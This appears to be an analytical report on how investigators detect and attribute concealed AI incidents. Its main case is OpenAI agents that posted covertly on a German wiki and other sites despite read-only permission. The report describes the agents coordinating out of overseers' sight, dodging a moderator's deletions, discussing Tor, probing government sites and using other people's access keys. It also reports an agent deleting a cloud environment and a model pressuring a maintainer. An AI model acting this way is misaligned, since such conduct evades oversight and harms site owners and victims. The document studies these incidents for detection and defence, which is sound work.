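DseWiki is a site for programmers that anyone can edit, like Wikipedia. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents seem to have been answering research questions under a time limit, with permission to read the web but not to post on it. They found that some older websites let them post anyway, and started leaving answers there for each other.

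*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents made test edits on a practice page outside DseWiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, more than one a minute, day and night. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

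The German wiki's moderator found the posts after nine days, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator apparently had no reason to think the posts were more than spam. As with the malicious package on PyPI, someone dealt with the nuisance without recognising it as an AI incident.

Published counts of the agents' activity differ. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) 18,000 messages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) gives 15,000 to 18,000 edits. These figures are compatible if 15,000 is a minimum, and they may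 differ partly because some sources count edits and others count messages, several of which can appear in one edit. "More than 15,000 edits" is the safest figure. The reported length of the episode also varies, from six weeks to SecurityWeek's three months. Some accounts may start with the test edits and others with the first DseWiki posts, but that doesn't explain the three-month figure, because Willison's full timeline, from 11 May to 2 July, covers less than two months.

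### How the researchers found it

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the DseWiki report for the Nightingale Collective. After the Hugging Face attack, they wanted to know whether other AI agents had been active on the internet. They had no tip about the wiki when they started. According to the report's appendix, which Willison quotes, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of software might let a system with read-only access leave messages. One of its answers was "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis". They then used a script to ask for examples of each kind. The second wiki on the resulting list was UseModWiki, the software DseWiki appears to run on.

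In effect, the researchers asked one company's model where another company's agents might go. Whether this would work again depends on how the agents ended up on the same wiki, which OpenAI has not explained. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the researchers' report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* was posted, thought each agent had searched for suitable sites separately and that DseWiki came early on the list. If so, investigators could use almost any capable model to predict the next meeting place. Willison suggests instead that training may have taught later agents to return to a site that had helped earlier ones. The choice of site could then be partly accidental and much harder to predict.

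The wiki's public edit history let the researchers recover pages that the moderator had deleted. They also published their data, which Willison turned into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can search. DseWiki was offline by the time SecurityWeek covered the case, but outsiders could still check the evidence because there was a copy elsewhere.

### What each piece of evidence proved

The edit history was good evidence that AI agents had written the posts. The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that they recognised the agents by their superhuman speed and their intense focus on technical questions typical of AI tests. The posters also called themselves and each other agents, and in three posts they used the word "swarm". An ordinary spam program could have posted as fast, but is unlikely to have discussed test answers or reacted to the moderator's deletions. An impostor could have faked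 all this by running many capable agents for weeks, but that would have been a lot of effort for a hoax on a site that almost nobody read.

The names were much weaker evidence of who was responsible. Ars Technica counted 3,700 of them, and about half suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can type a name into a wiki, and somebody who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would probably have chosen names like these. An agent could also have given the wrong company's name, for example if its developer had trained it on another company's outputs.

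Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This was consistent with OpenAI being the source but did not rule out many other suspects, because Azure rents computers to the public and an impostor could have been a customer.

The most persuasive clue was that people from OpenAI seemed to have visited the wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities "tied to known OpenAI urls". The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found out about the agents and shut them down. How easily an impostor could have faked these visits depends on what the logs recorded. If they recorded network addresses, the visits would be hard to fake, because a website sends its pages back to the visitor's address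 and an impostor would not normally receive pages sent to someone else's. If they recorded the URL of the page the visitor came from, the visits would be easy to fake, because the visitor's browser supplies that URL.

Even a real visit would show only that someone at OpenAI had looked at the wiki. The timing suggests that the company could turn the agents off, but accounts of the timing differ. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, and these might have been part of a later investigation. If employees also visited just before 22 June, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than ten weeks before the public did. Reuters' sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident only "weeks ago". The earlier visit and the sources' account could both be true if the staff who stopped the agents did not tell senior managers,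 as happened with the message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

Together, the clues pointed to OpenAI more strongly than to anyone else. An innocent explanation would have to account for the names, the cloud service and the visits. Still, Ars Technica reports that the researchers considered their attribution to OpenAI an educated guess. They had only the posts to work from and couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

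### OpenAI's confirmation

Reuters and the researchers published on Friday 4 September. OpenAI first said it could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not seen, since both had refused to share it in advance. On Saturday the company confirmed that the agents were its own, in a statement about the "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement.

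Nolan noted that the statement did not say when OpenAI had learned of the incident. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had behaved in a way its developers did not intend, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It promised to publish a reporting framework in the coming weeks. It denied that the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki were hacking, although Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London had told Reuters that they amounted to a hacking attempt.

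OpenAI therefore confirmed the incident within about a day of publication, but 75 days after the main activity had stopped. The public messages alone may not have been enough to make it confirm. Reuters also had two sources who said OpenAI already knew, so a denial would have been risky. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by confirming, because the agents had mostly filled an abandoned wiki with test answers.

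The evidence had been on public websites for about two months after the agents stopped, and apparently nobody outside OpenAI had understood it, so a company could reasonably have hoped that nobody ever would. This weakens Willison's view that a cover-up made no sense when the evidence was public.

### The searches that followed

Other people found more sites within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of its finds were a handful of posts. Many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any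 company.

Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that by 9 September six sets of investigators agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23 credible cases. These lists overlap, so the counts should not be added together. Reuters could not verify every claim.

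The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and link-shortening services run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July, according to Nolan. They also used simple text-sharing sites to exchange more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

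Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found in Vanderbilt's public web statistics that agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests also contained queries for an FBI crime-statistics site and someone's access key, which were recorded in a log that anyone could read. The researchers said the agents had used exposed keys to get around limits on automated access, but had not hacked a private FBI database. Someone searching only for suspicious messages could easily have missed this log.

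Many of the investigators connected the new sites to DseWiki through identical strings of data posted at around the same time. A long, distinctive string is good evidence because two unrelated groups of agents are unlikely to produce it by chance. Similar usernames and questions about the same obscure statistics are weaker evidence. OpenAI's confirmation also helped, because it meant that a strong link to the DseWiki posts was a link to OpenAI too.

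At least some of the six sets of investigators started from the same DseWiki posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be. They could all have made the same mistake about a common name or phrase. Posts that appeared after 4 September are also more suspect, because by then a hoaxer could have copied the agents' style from the news. A site's edit history or an archived copy can show that a post was made before that date.

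When Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used, OpenAI said only that it was conducting a broader review. Helmut Leitner, an Austrian who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said the company had not contacted him. Site owners might therefore learn of such incidents from volunteers sooner than from the developer.

Small traces were much easier to find once the researchers had found a large one. Thirty edits on an old chemistry wiki would probably have looked like ordinary spam to anyone who had not seen the DseWiki messages. Investigators might never identify a group of agents that left only small traces.

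### Would a secret system be so easy to read?

Outsiders could understand the DseWiki trace because the agents wrote in plain language, named their maker and used a site with a public edit history. Nobody at OpenAI had designed any of this to help investigators, and a different system might leave traces that are much harder to interpret.

| Feature of the DseWiki trace | Would it hold for a secret state system? | Would it hold for agents that hide? |
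|---|---|---|
| Messages in plain language | Probably, if separate agents need to understand each other | No, if they encrypt their messages or agree on a code |
| Names that mention the maker | Doubtful: the laboratory may not tell its models who made them | Probably not, and they might name another organisation |
| A site with a public edit history | Only if the agents reach the internet and choose such a site | Doubtful: they could choose sites that keep no history |
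| Traffic from a recognisable network | Perhaps, especially if the laboratory uses addresses registered to the state | No, if they send it through other people's computers |

A state's agents could be easier to trace than OpenAI's, because a national laboratory might connect to the internet through its own network. OpenAI's agents used a cloud service with many customers. If 10,000 edits came from addresses registered to a defence ministry, an investigator would have a better lead than the name "OpenAIResearcher". But if a government built its model from an open-weight one, the agents might mislead investigators by naming the company that published the weights.

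The DseWiki agents made some effort to hide. They discussed using Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from, and SecurityWeek reports that they changed the style of their posts to get past the moderator. But they seem to have worried about the moderator and OpenAI's monitoring rather than outside investigators. Many kept using names that pointed to OpenAI. Their carelessness is weak evidence of how agents would behave if they expected outsiders to search for them, or if a government had trained them to conceal its role.

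Publishing the method behind a successful search could also help later agents avoid detection. A comment on LessWrong indicates that the researchers' website refused requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, presumably to keep the companies' models from reading about the investigation. Blocking those servers is unlikely to help for long, because news articles have described the method.

The DseWiki agents left about five messages for every name they used. If each of the 1,200 agents in the invented case used one name and left as many messages, the total would be about 6,000. Anyone who looked at a dormant wiki would notice that many messages, but people might miss them among the other posts on a busy forum.

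The agents might also leave no public messages. Agents from the national laboratory would have little reason to use a public wiki if they had an internal server for their notes, as the agents behind the Hugging Face attack did. The DseWiki case shows that an AI incident can leave public traces, but finding none would be weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

### Setting out decoys

An investigator can also try to attract agents instead of searching for them afterwards. A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer set up to look like a worthwhile target and record everything a visitor does. It has no legitimate users, so every visitor is at least a little suspicious. Its owner can decide in advance which records to keep and can stop anyone else from deleting them, which an investigator relying on DseWiki's public records cannot do.

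AI agents are hard to tell apart from the ordinary programs that constantly scan the internet for weak passwords and known flaws. A decoy can display a written instruction that a simple program would ignore but a language model might follow. It can also time the replies, since a person would usually take longer to read and answer than a model. Neither check is certain, because a cautious agent could ignore the instruction and a human attacker could paste it into a chatbot.

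Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is a decoy project that looks for AI agents carrying out attacks. On its public dashboard, the ten busiest network addresses account for about 808,000 attempts, one of them for more than 156,000. Most of these attempts probably come from ordinary automated attacks rather than AI agents. China is the largest source, with 15.74% of the activity, followed by the United States with 13.26%, but these figures are a poor guide to responsibility because attackers often work through computers in other countries.

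There seems to be no published false-positive rate for this kind of decoy, so it is hard to know how far to trust a single detection. Even a test that wrongly identified only one ordinary attempt in 1,000 as the work of an AI agent would produce about 800 false alarms from those ten addresses alone. An investigator would need further evidence before accusing anyone. None of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 appears to have been discovered through a decoy.

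A decoy wiki might work better than a decoy server for finding agents like those on DseWiki. A few hundred messages would stand out on a wiki that normally gets two edits a year, while a few agents are easy to miss on a server that attracts hundreds of thousands of break-in attempts. The investigator would still have to rule out advertising spam, which should be fairly easy when the posters are exchanging answers about construction wages. Setting up several such wikis, using software that AI models tend to suggest, would improve the odds of attracting agents.

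A decoy wiki would also give runaway agents somewhere to coordinate, so its owner would have to watch it closely and decide when to shut it down. Shutting it down immediately might prevent harm but would cut off the evidence, and the agents might move elsewhere. The owner would also have to decide whether to alert the suspected developer. Doing so might stop the agents, but it would also warn an operator who wanted to hide them.

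One LessWrong commenter proposed regular sweeps of the internet for agent activity, partly to save evidence before agents or site administrators remove it. Frequent sweeps would have been useful on DseWiki, where the first clean-up came nine days after the first posts. Sweeps would also give investigators dated copies from before an incident became news, which would make later hoaxes easier to reject. Both sweeps and decoys could miss agents that never used a public site, but neither requires cooperation from the government that lost control of them.

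## Working back from harm to an AI cause

The first public sign of a concealed AI incident might be the harm it causes, such as a power cut, a market crash, an outbreak of disease or a wave of fraud. Such harm is usually public, but it is poor evidence of who or what caused it. The fallout over Sweden contained a mixture of isotopes that only a reactor produces, whereas a blackout looks the same whether an AI agent, a careless engineer or a faulty switch disconnected the power station.

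An investigator therefore has to rule out the ordinary causes and then find a record of what gave the fatal instruction. The AI system's operator often holds that record.

| Harm | Visible at once | Ordinary causes to exclude | Evidence of an AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | Loss of service, its time and extent | Equipment faults, bad settings, staff errors, human hackers | Command records that show an agent gave the instruction, and the agent's own logs |
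| Market crash | Prices and trading volumes | Bad news, large human orders, simpler trading programs | Orders traced to an account, and the logs of the agent that used it |
| Disease outbreak | Cases, symptoms and places | Natural infection, a laboratory accident, an attack planned without AI | Conversations with a model, or a model's designs on a seized computer |
| Fraud or propaganda | Losses, complaints, copied websites | Larger human teams, stolen customer lists | Accounts with an AI developer, or the operators' files and payments |

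### Excluding the ordinary causes of a blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Nobody has shown that AI played any part, but the investigation illustrates how much work it takes to exclude a cause. The blackout affected nearly 60 million people, and the last of them got power back after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The collapse took 84 seconds. In the sequence given in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), generators began dropping off the Spanish grid just after 12:32. Voltage then rose, which made safety equipment disconnect more generators, and the whole system failed before 12:34.

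Seven weeks later the Spanish government announced that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. More than 75 people in six teams had checked the grid operator, control centres around the country and the power stations, according to La Moncloa (2025), the prime minister's office. Modern Power Systems reports that the teams went through 133 gigabytes of data. An outside investigator could not have made these checks without the government's help.

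Explaining what had happened took much longer. In October a European expert panel still did not know why several groups of generators had disconnected, and it lacked data from Spanish companies. The grid also had too few sensors that take rapid, precisely timed readings, so the panel could not fully reconstruct the minutes before the blackout, according to Digital Substation. In its final report, almost 11 months after the event, the panel blamed a combination of many factors, including swings in power, gaps in voltage control and the disconnections themselves, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

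If an agent had caused one of those disconnections, it would have been one factor among many. A government could have published an accurate account of all the other factors and left out the agent. A search for intruders might also have missed an agent that had permission to be there.

### An agent with permission

An AI agent may have caused a 13-hour interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. The Decoder reports that four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had set the access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also says that the fault affected only a cost-tracking service in one region, and that no customer asked about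 it.

The two accounts are compatible. A person may have given the tool too much access, and the tool may then have chosen a destructive way to do its job. Whether AI "caused" the outage depends partly on the definition of "cause", but outsiders also lack the facts they would need to argue the question, because Amazon never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

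A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's website and app. Internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the failures. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The documents alone do not show whether the deletion was a cover-up or the correction of a mistake.

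### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-studied example of harm from automated systems, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, predates today's AI. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss within another 15. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The fall temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016).

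In the flash crash, everyone could see the losses within minutes, and no news explained them. The Los Angeles Times reported in *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010) that many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, investigated the crash. Their staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and a full report after almost five months, on 30 September. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) notes that they had to collect records of more than 19 billion traded shares.

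The staff concluded that a mutual fund company had set off the crash in a market that was already nervous. The company used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's description of the program, which aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, it would try to sell about 900 in the next minute, or about 1,800 if panic doubled the volume. The program sold roughly 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, until the exchange paused trading for five seconds and prices began to recover.

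The program had followed its instructions, so investigators had no malfunction to find. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said when the report came out that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program for "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini price for over two hours before the crash, and that this contributed to the conditions that led to it. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The summary of his plea in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* does not mention the crash, so his conviction did not settle what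 caused it.

Aldrich and colleagues bought records of the orders as well as the completed trades, and concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. His orders were too far from the current price, and orders like that had little or no effect on later prices. The data fitted the regulators' original explanation better. But they could not rule him out completely, because some other firm's program might have reacted to his orders, and they had no access to the designs of the programs trading that day. They also found that reports of some trades were arriving up to 90 seconds late, but could not tell whether the delays had helped to cause the crash or were just a symptom of it.

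Even testing the popular suspicion of high-frequency traders required confidential data. The exchange does not publish traders' identities, so Kirilenko and colleagues got account-level records through the CFTC. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

This investigation had close to ideal conditions. The exchange had recorded every E-mini order, regulators could demand the remaining records, and nobody disputed that programs had done much of the trading. Researchers still disagreed about the cause six years later. If a state's runaway agents caused a crash on an exchange abroad today, the state could not erase the exchange's records, which would show the accounts the agents had used. But it could withhold the agents' logs, and without those an investigator might never learn why the agents had traded.

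### Outbreaks, fraud and propaganda

Physical evidence can sometimes show whether a disease outbreak was natural or came from a leak, as the map of victims did at Sverdlovsk. But such evidence would not show whether an AI model had advised the person who made the germ. The ten incidents in Gomez and colleagues' stress test included an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The suspect already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Their first criterion is whether AI was a causal factor, so they discarded the case.

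In such cases, the evidence is split between people who have no reason to talk to each other. A developer may see a user ask for help with a poison but never learn whether anyone fell ill, and the doctors treating the victims don't see the conversation. Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting for this reason. Compulsory reporting would not help if the poisoner ran an open-weight model on a private computer, because no developer would have a record to report.

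Fraud is easier to measure because banks already compare their losses with a normal level and investigate when losses rise too far above it. A sudden rise would show that something had changed, but the cause could be a gang that had hired more callers or bought a stolen list of customers. To show that AI was responsible, an investigator would need more direct evidence, such as records from the fraudsters' accounts with an AI company.

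The most striking result of the stress test in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) concerned propaganda. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for a group of influence campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles. National intelligence agencies, investigative journalists and independent media auditors identified the group, but the campaigns "produced no signal in any developer's systems". Gomez and Machado write that the developers would have missed the pattern even if they had all pooled their data.

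The Pravda network's campaign suggests why. The network published pro-Kremlin material on more than 280 websites so that AI models would learn from it. Its operators did not need an account with an AI developer, and anyone could test the models' answers for the effect. The ratings firm NewsGuard did so and found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

This is good evidence that developers can miss a whole campaign, but it doesn't show how often they do, because it comes from one group of related cases in a small, hand-picked sample. In another of the ten cases, Anthropic detected and disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Claude. The GRU campaigns were also deliberate, so they had paymasters, contractors and websites for journalists to find. An accidental loss of control might have none of these.

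### Blaming AI too soon

People can also blame AI for an event it did not cause. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, in an attack that killed at least 175 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People quickly suspected AI, partly because of earlier reports that the US military was using Claude. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. A notice on the page warns readers not to treat the entry as the OECD's official view.

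Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Later reporting partly supports them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the warning was missed and the relevant computer systems were not connected.

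That does not entirely rule out AI as a cause. The same article reports that Claude, running inside a military system called Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest, and that investigators were examining whether AI was at fault. The US military has the records that could settle the question, but it declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had played a role. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the government had neither released its findings nor directly accepted blame.

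People also rush to blame technologies other than AI. After the Iberian blackout, many news outlets blamed renewable energy with very little data, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. A false accusation would be especially damaging for someone investigating a concealed incident, because a government that could disprove it would find it easier to dismiss the next accusation.

An example with invented numbers shows how easy it is to make this mistake. Suppose that AI agents cause 10 of every 1,000 large outages, and that some clue, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them, appears in 9 of those 10 outages and in a tenth of the other 990. The clue would then appear in 108 outages, of which only 9, or one in 12, had an AI cause. The same problem arises in real investigations when AI-caused harm is rare and the clue is common. Speed was a useful clue on DseWiki because people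 normally edit wikis by hand. It is much less useful on a power grid or a stock exchange, where ordinary machines have acted within fractions of a second for years.

### When the cause would be clear

The strongest case would probably come from many victims with matching records. Suppose the invented laboratory's agents had disrupted 30 companies in several countries instead of entering one. A bad software update could also hit 30 companies at once, but it would do much the same thing to each, whereas agents would adapt to each company's defences. An update or a power fault would not explain logs showing thousands of different attempts, made day and night, with the same odd file names and outside storage account. A large team of human hackers might, though their speed would be hard to explain. Because the companies would be in several countries, no single government could seize all 30 sets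 of logs.

However, someone would have to combine the companies' logs, because each company might see only a minor failure and repair it. EU rules already require financial firms to group computer incidents that have the same root cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

A system could also announce itself. Another case in the stress test involved an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, but its operator and the model behind it remained unidentified. Anyone can sign a message as an escaped AI. An announcement would be more convincing if it included something outsiders could check, such as an advance warning of exactly which systems would fail and when. Even that might prove only that the sender controlled the attack, since a human attacker could give the same warning.

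## Tracing an event to a developer and to a state

On 30 November 2026 the Canadian government announced that intruders, apparently using AI tools, had got into its networks and breached the online system for import and export permits, which covers military goods. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. Canada had its own logs and police powers, but it did not name the attackers. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that the government did not link the activity to recent attacks on Britain's welfare department and the European Commission either. Officials may have known more than they said, but recognising that attackers used AI tools does not establish who they were.

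To trace an event to a government, an investigator must establish which machines the activity came from, which model controlled them, who operated the model, and whether a state is responsible for that operator. A good answer to one of these questions often helps little with the next.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Where the chain usually breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Network addresses and server names in the victim's logs, cloud companies' records | The operator rented or hijacked the machines, or sent its requests through another website |
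| Which model? | The developer's records, the agents' writing, a fingerprint match with a known model | Many people can run the same model |
| Which operator? | Payments, account registrations, the agents' logs, witnesses | The account belongs to someone else, or a contractor ran the model |
| Which state? | Ownership, contracts, orders, officials' statements | The government says the operator acted alone |

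### How the links come apart

A cloud company rents the same computers to many customers, so a network address may identify only the cloud company. That company knows which account rented the machine and who paid for it, but it is much more likely to tell a court than a journalist. In the Hugging Face case, shared credentials and a server name helped identify the customer, but only after OpenAI and its victim had compared records.

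Stolen accounts can make an innocent person look responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the agents that queried an FBI crime-statistics site used other people's access keys, including one left on an obscure page of the code-sharing site GitHub. If the FBI site recorded visitors by their keys, its logs would have pointed to the keys' owners.

Identifying an open-weight model or free agent software used in an attack does not identify its operator, because other people can use the same tool. In July 2026 the security firm Hunt.io reported an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry. It had recovered logs showing that the intruder left Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, to work unattended. According to the AI Incident Database, the intruder is unidentified and the ministry had not publicly confirmed a breach.

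Even when a developer keeps its weights private, someone else may be running the model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during tests run by Irregular, a security startup. An investigator who had recognised Gemini would have suspected Google's staff of running it. Meta's model also broke into another company while Irregular was testing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

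The operator can also be a government body. That summer the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a British ministry, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. Because Anthropic is an American company, someone who knew only the model's name would have traced the episode to the wrong country.

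### Combining several clues

Investigators usually have several suggestive clues but no conclusive one. Suppose five laboratories could have run the agents in the invented case, and no evidence yet points to one more than the others. The odds that Laboratory A was responsible are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

The investigator then finds that the agents used names mentioning Laboratory A, and judges this ten times more likely if A ran them than if another laboratory did. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. The agents' web requests also contain labels that mention A, which the investigator judges twenty times more likely if A was responsible. This raises the odds to 200 to 4 and the probability to 98%.

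The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that among cases with the same operator, finding one clue doesn't make the other more likely. Names and labels could easily fail this condition, because an agent that wrongly believes A made it might put A's name in both places. If the names and labels always appear together, the labels add no information and the probability stays at 71%.

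Someone could also have planted both clues. If A were responsible, assume the clues would certainly appear. If another laboratory were responsible, they would appear by chance in only 1 case in 200 (one-tenth times one-twentieth). But if there is also a 10% chance that the other laboratory would frame A by planting both, the clues would appear in about 10.5% of the cases where A was not responsible, instead of 0.5%. They would then be less than ten times as likely to appear when A was responsible as when it was not, and the probability that A was responsible would fall from 98% to about 71%. With a 50% chance of framing, it would fall to 33%, not much above the investigator's initial 20%.

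The result also depends on which laboratories are on the starting list. With 20 equally likely laboratories instead of five, the same two clues would give a 91% probability that the suspected laboratory was responsible, assuming the clues are independent and genuine. If the responsible laboratory is secret and so missing from the list, the calculation can assign a high probability to the wrong one.

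Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, found that agents had scanned a United Nations statistics platform more than 16,000 times between April and June 2026. Howard-Jones judged it "highly likely" that OpenAI had operated the agents, partly because of clues of this kind. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* lists labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and "OAI_META_1312" among the evidence, along with a connection to a public wiki associated with OpenAI's agents. The wiki connection is more useful than another label because it links the scans to a different set of records. OpenAI did not confirm the finding, but said it was reviewing the evidence and had offered the UN a briefing.

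An innocent party is less likely to be framed for an accident than for a planned attack, because nobody planned the accident. But a government could still add false traces afterwards. The most valuable clues are held by different organisations and would be hard for one person to fake together, such as a cloud company's payment record and a victim's server log.

### The Canadian archive requests

Transluce's investigation of the requests to Library and Archives Canada is a good example of a failed attribution. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Of the 899 requests, 13 were attempts to exploit possible security flaws. The service answered these attempts with an empty record page, according to RTVI's Russian-language account of the findings, *Канадский госсайт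 пытались взломать ИИ-агенты*.

The tracing failed at the step of identifying the machines, because the agents had sent their requests through the Portuguese web archive. The Canadian server's logs would probably show the archive's address rather than the agents'. RTVI reports that the archive made such requests public by default, which is why Transluce could study them.

The remaining evidence was the agents' behaviour. They had used the same archive as agents already linked to OpenAI, at about the same time, and had collected obscure data just as aggressively and probed for weaknesses. These similarities made OpenAI a reasonable suspect, but other developers' agents can behave similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report from October that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models also tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark tests. If OpenAI's agents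 were only twice as likely as other developers' agents to use the tactics seen in the Canadian case, those tactics would raise the probability that OpenAI was responsible from, say, 20% to just 33%.

Transluce had more evidence in the US Education Department case. On 17 June, agents sent the department's civil rights data site more than 200,000 requests, over 10,000 of which carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests fitted one question from DeepSearchQA, a test of web research that Google publishes. The test doesn't identify the developer, since any developer could have used it. Anyone could also have added the tag, but a hoax is unlikely because the requests came before any news of OpenAI's runaway agents.

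The earlier report *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described attempts to hack three public data providers through a website-scanning service. It linked two of the attempts to the DseWiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. It did not link the third, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, to those agents. One of the better clues was that similar requests through the scanning service, which had numbered in the thousands, stopped on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which would be unlikely if the two had unrelated operators.

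Transluce had no link that strong for the Canadian requests. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. A match in OpenAI's logs could settle the question, but if the company found none, outsiders would have to trust its search.

### Accusing China: GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic publicly attributed an AI-run spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

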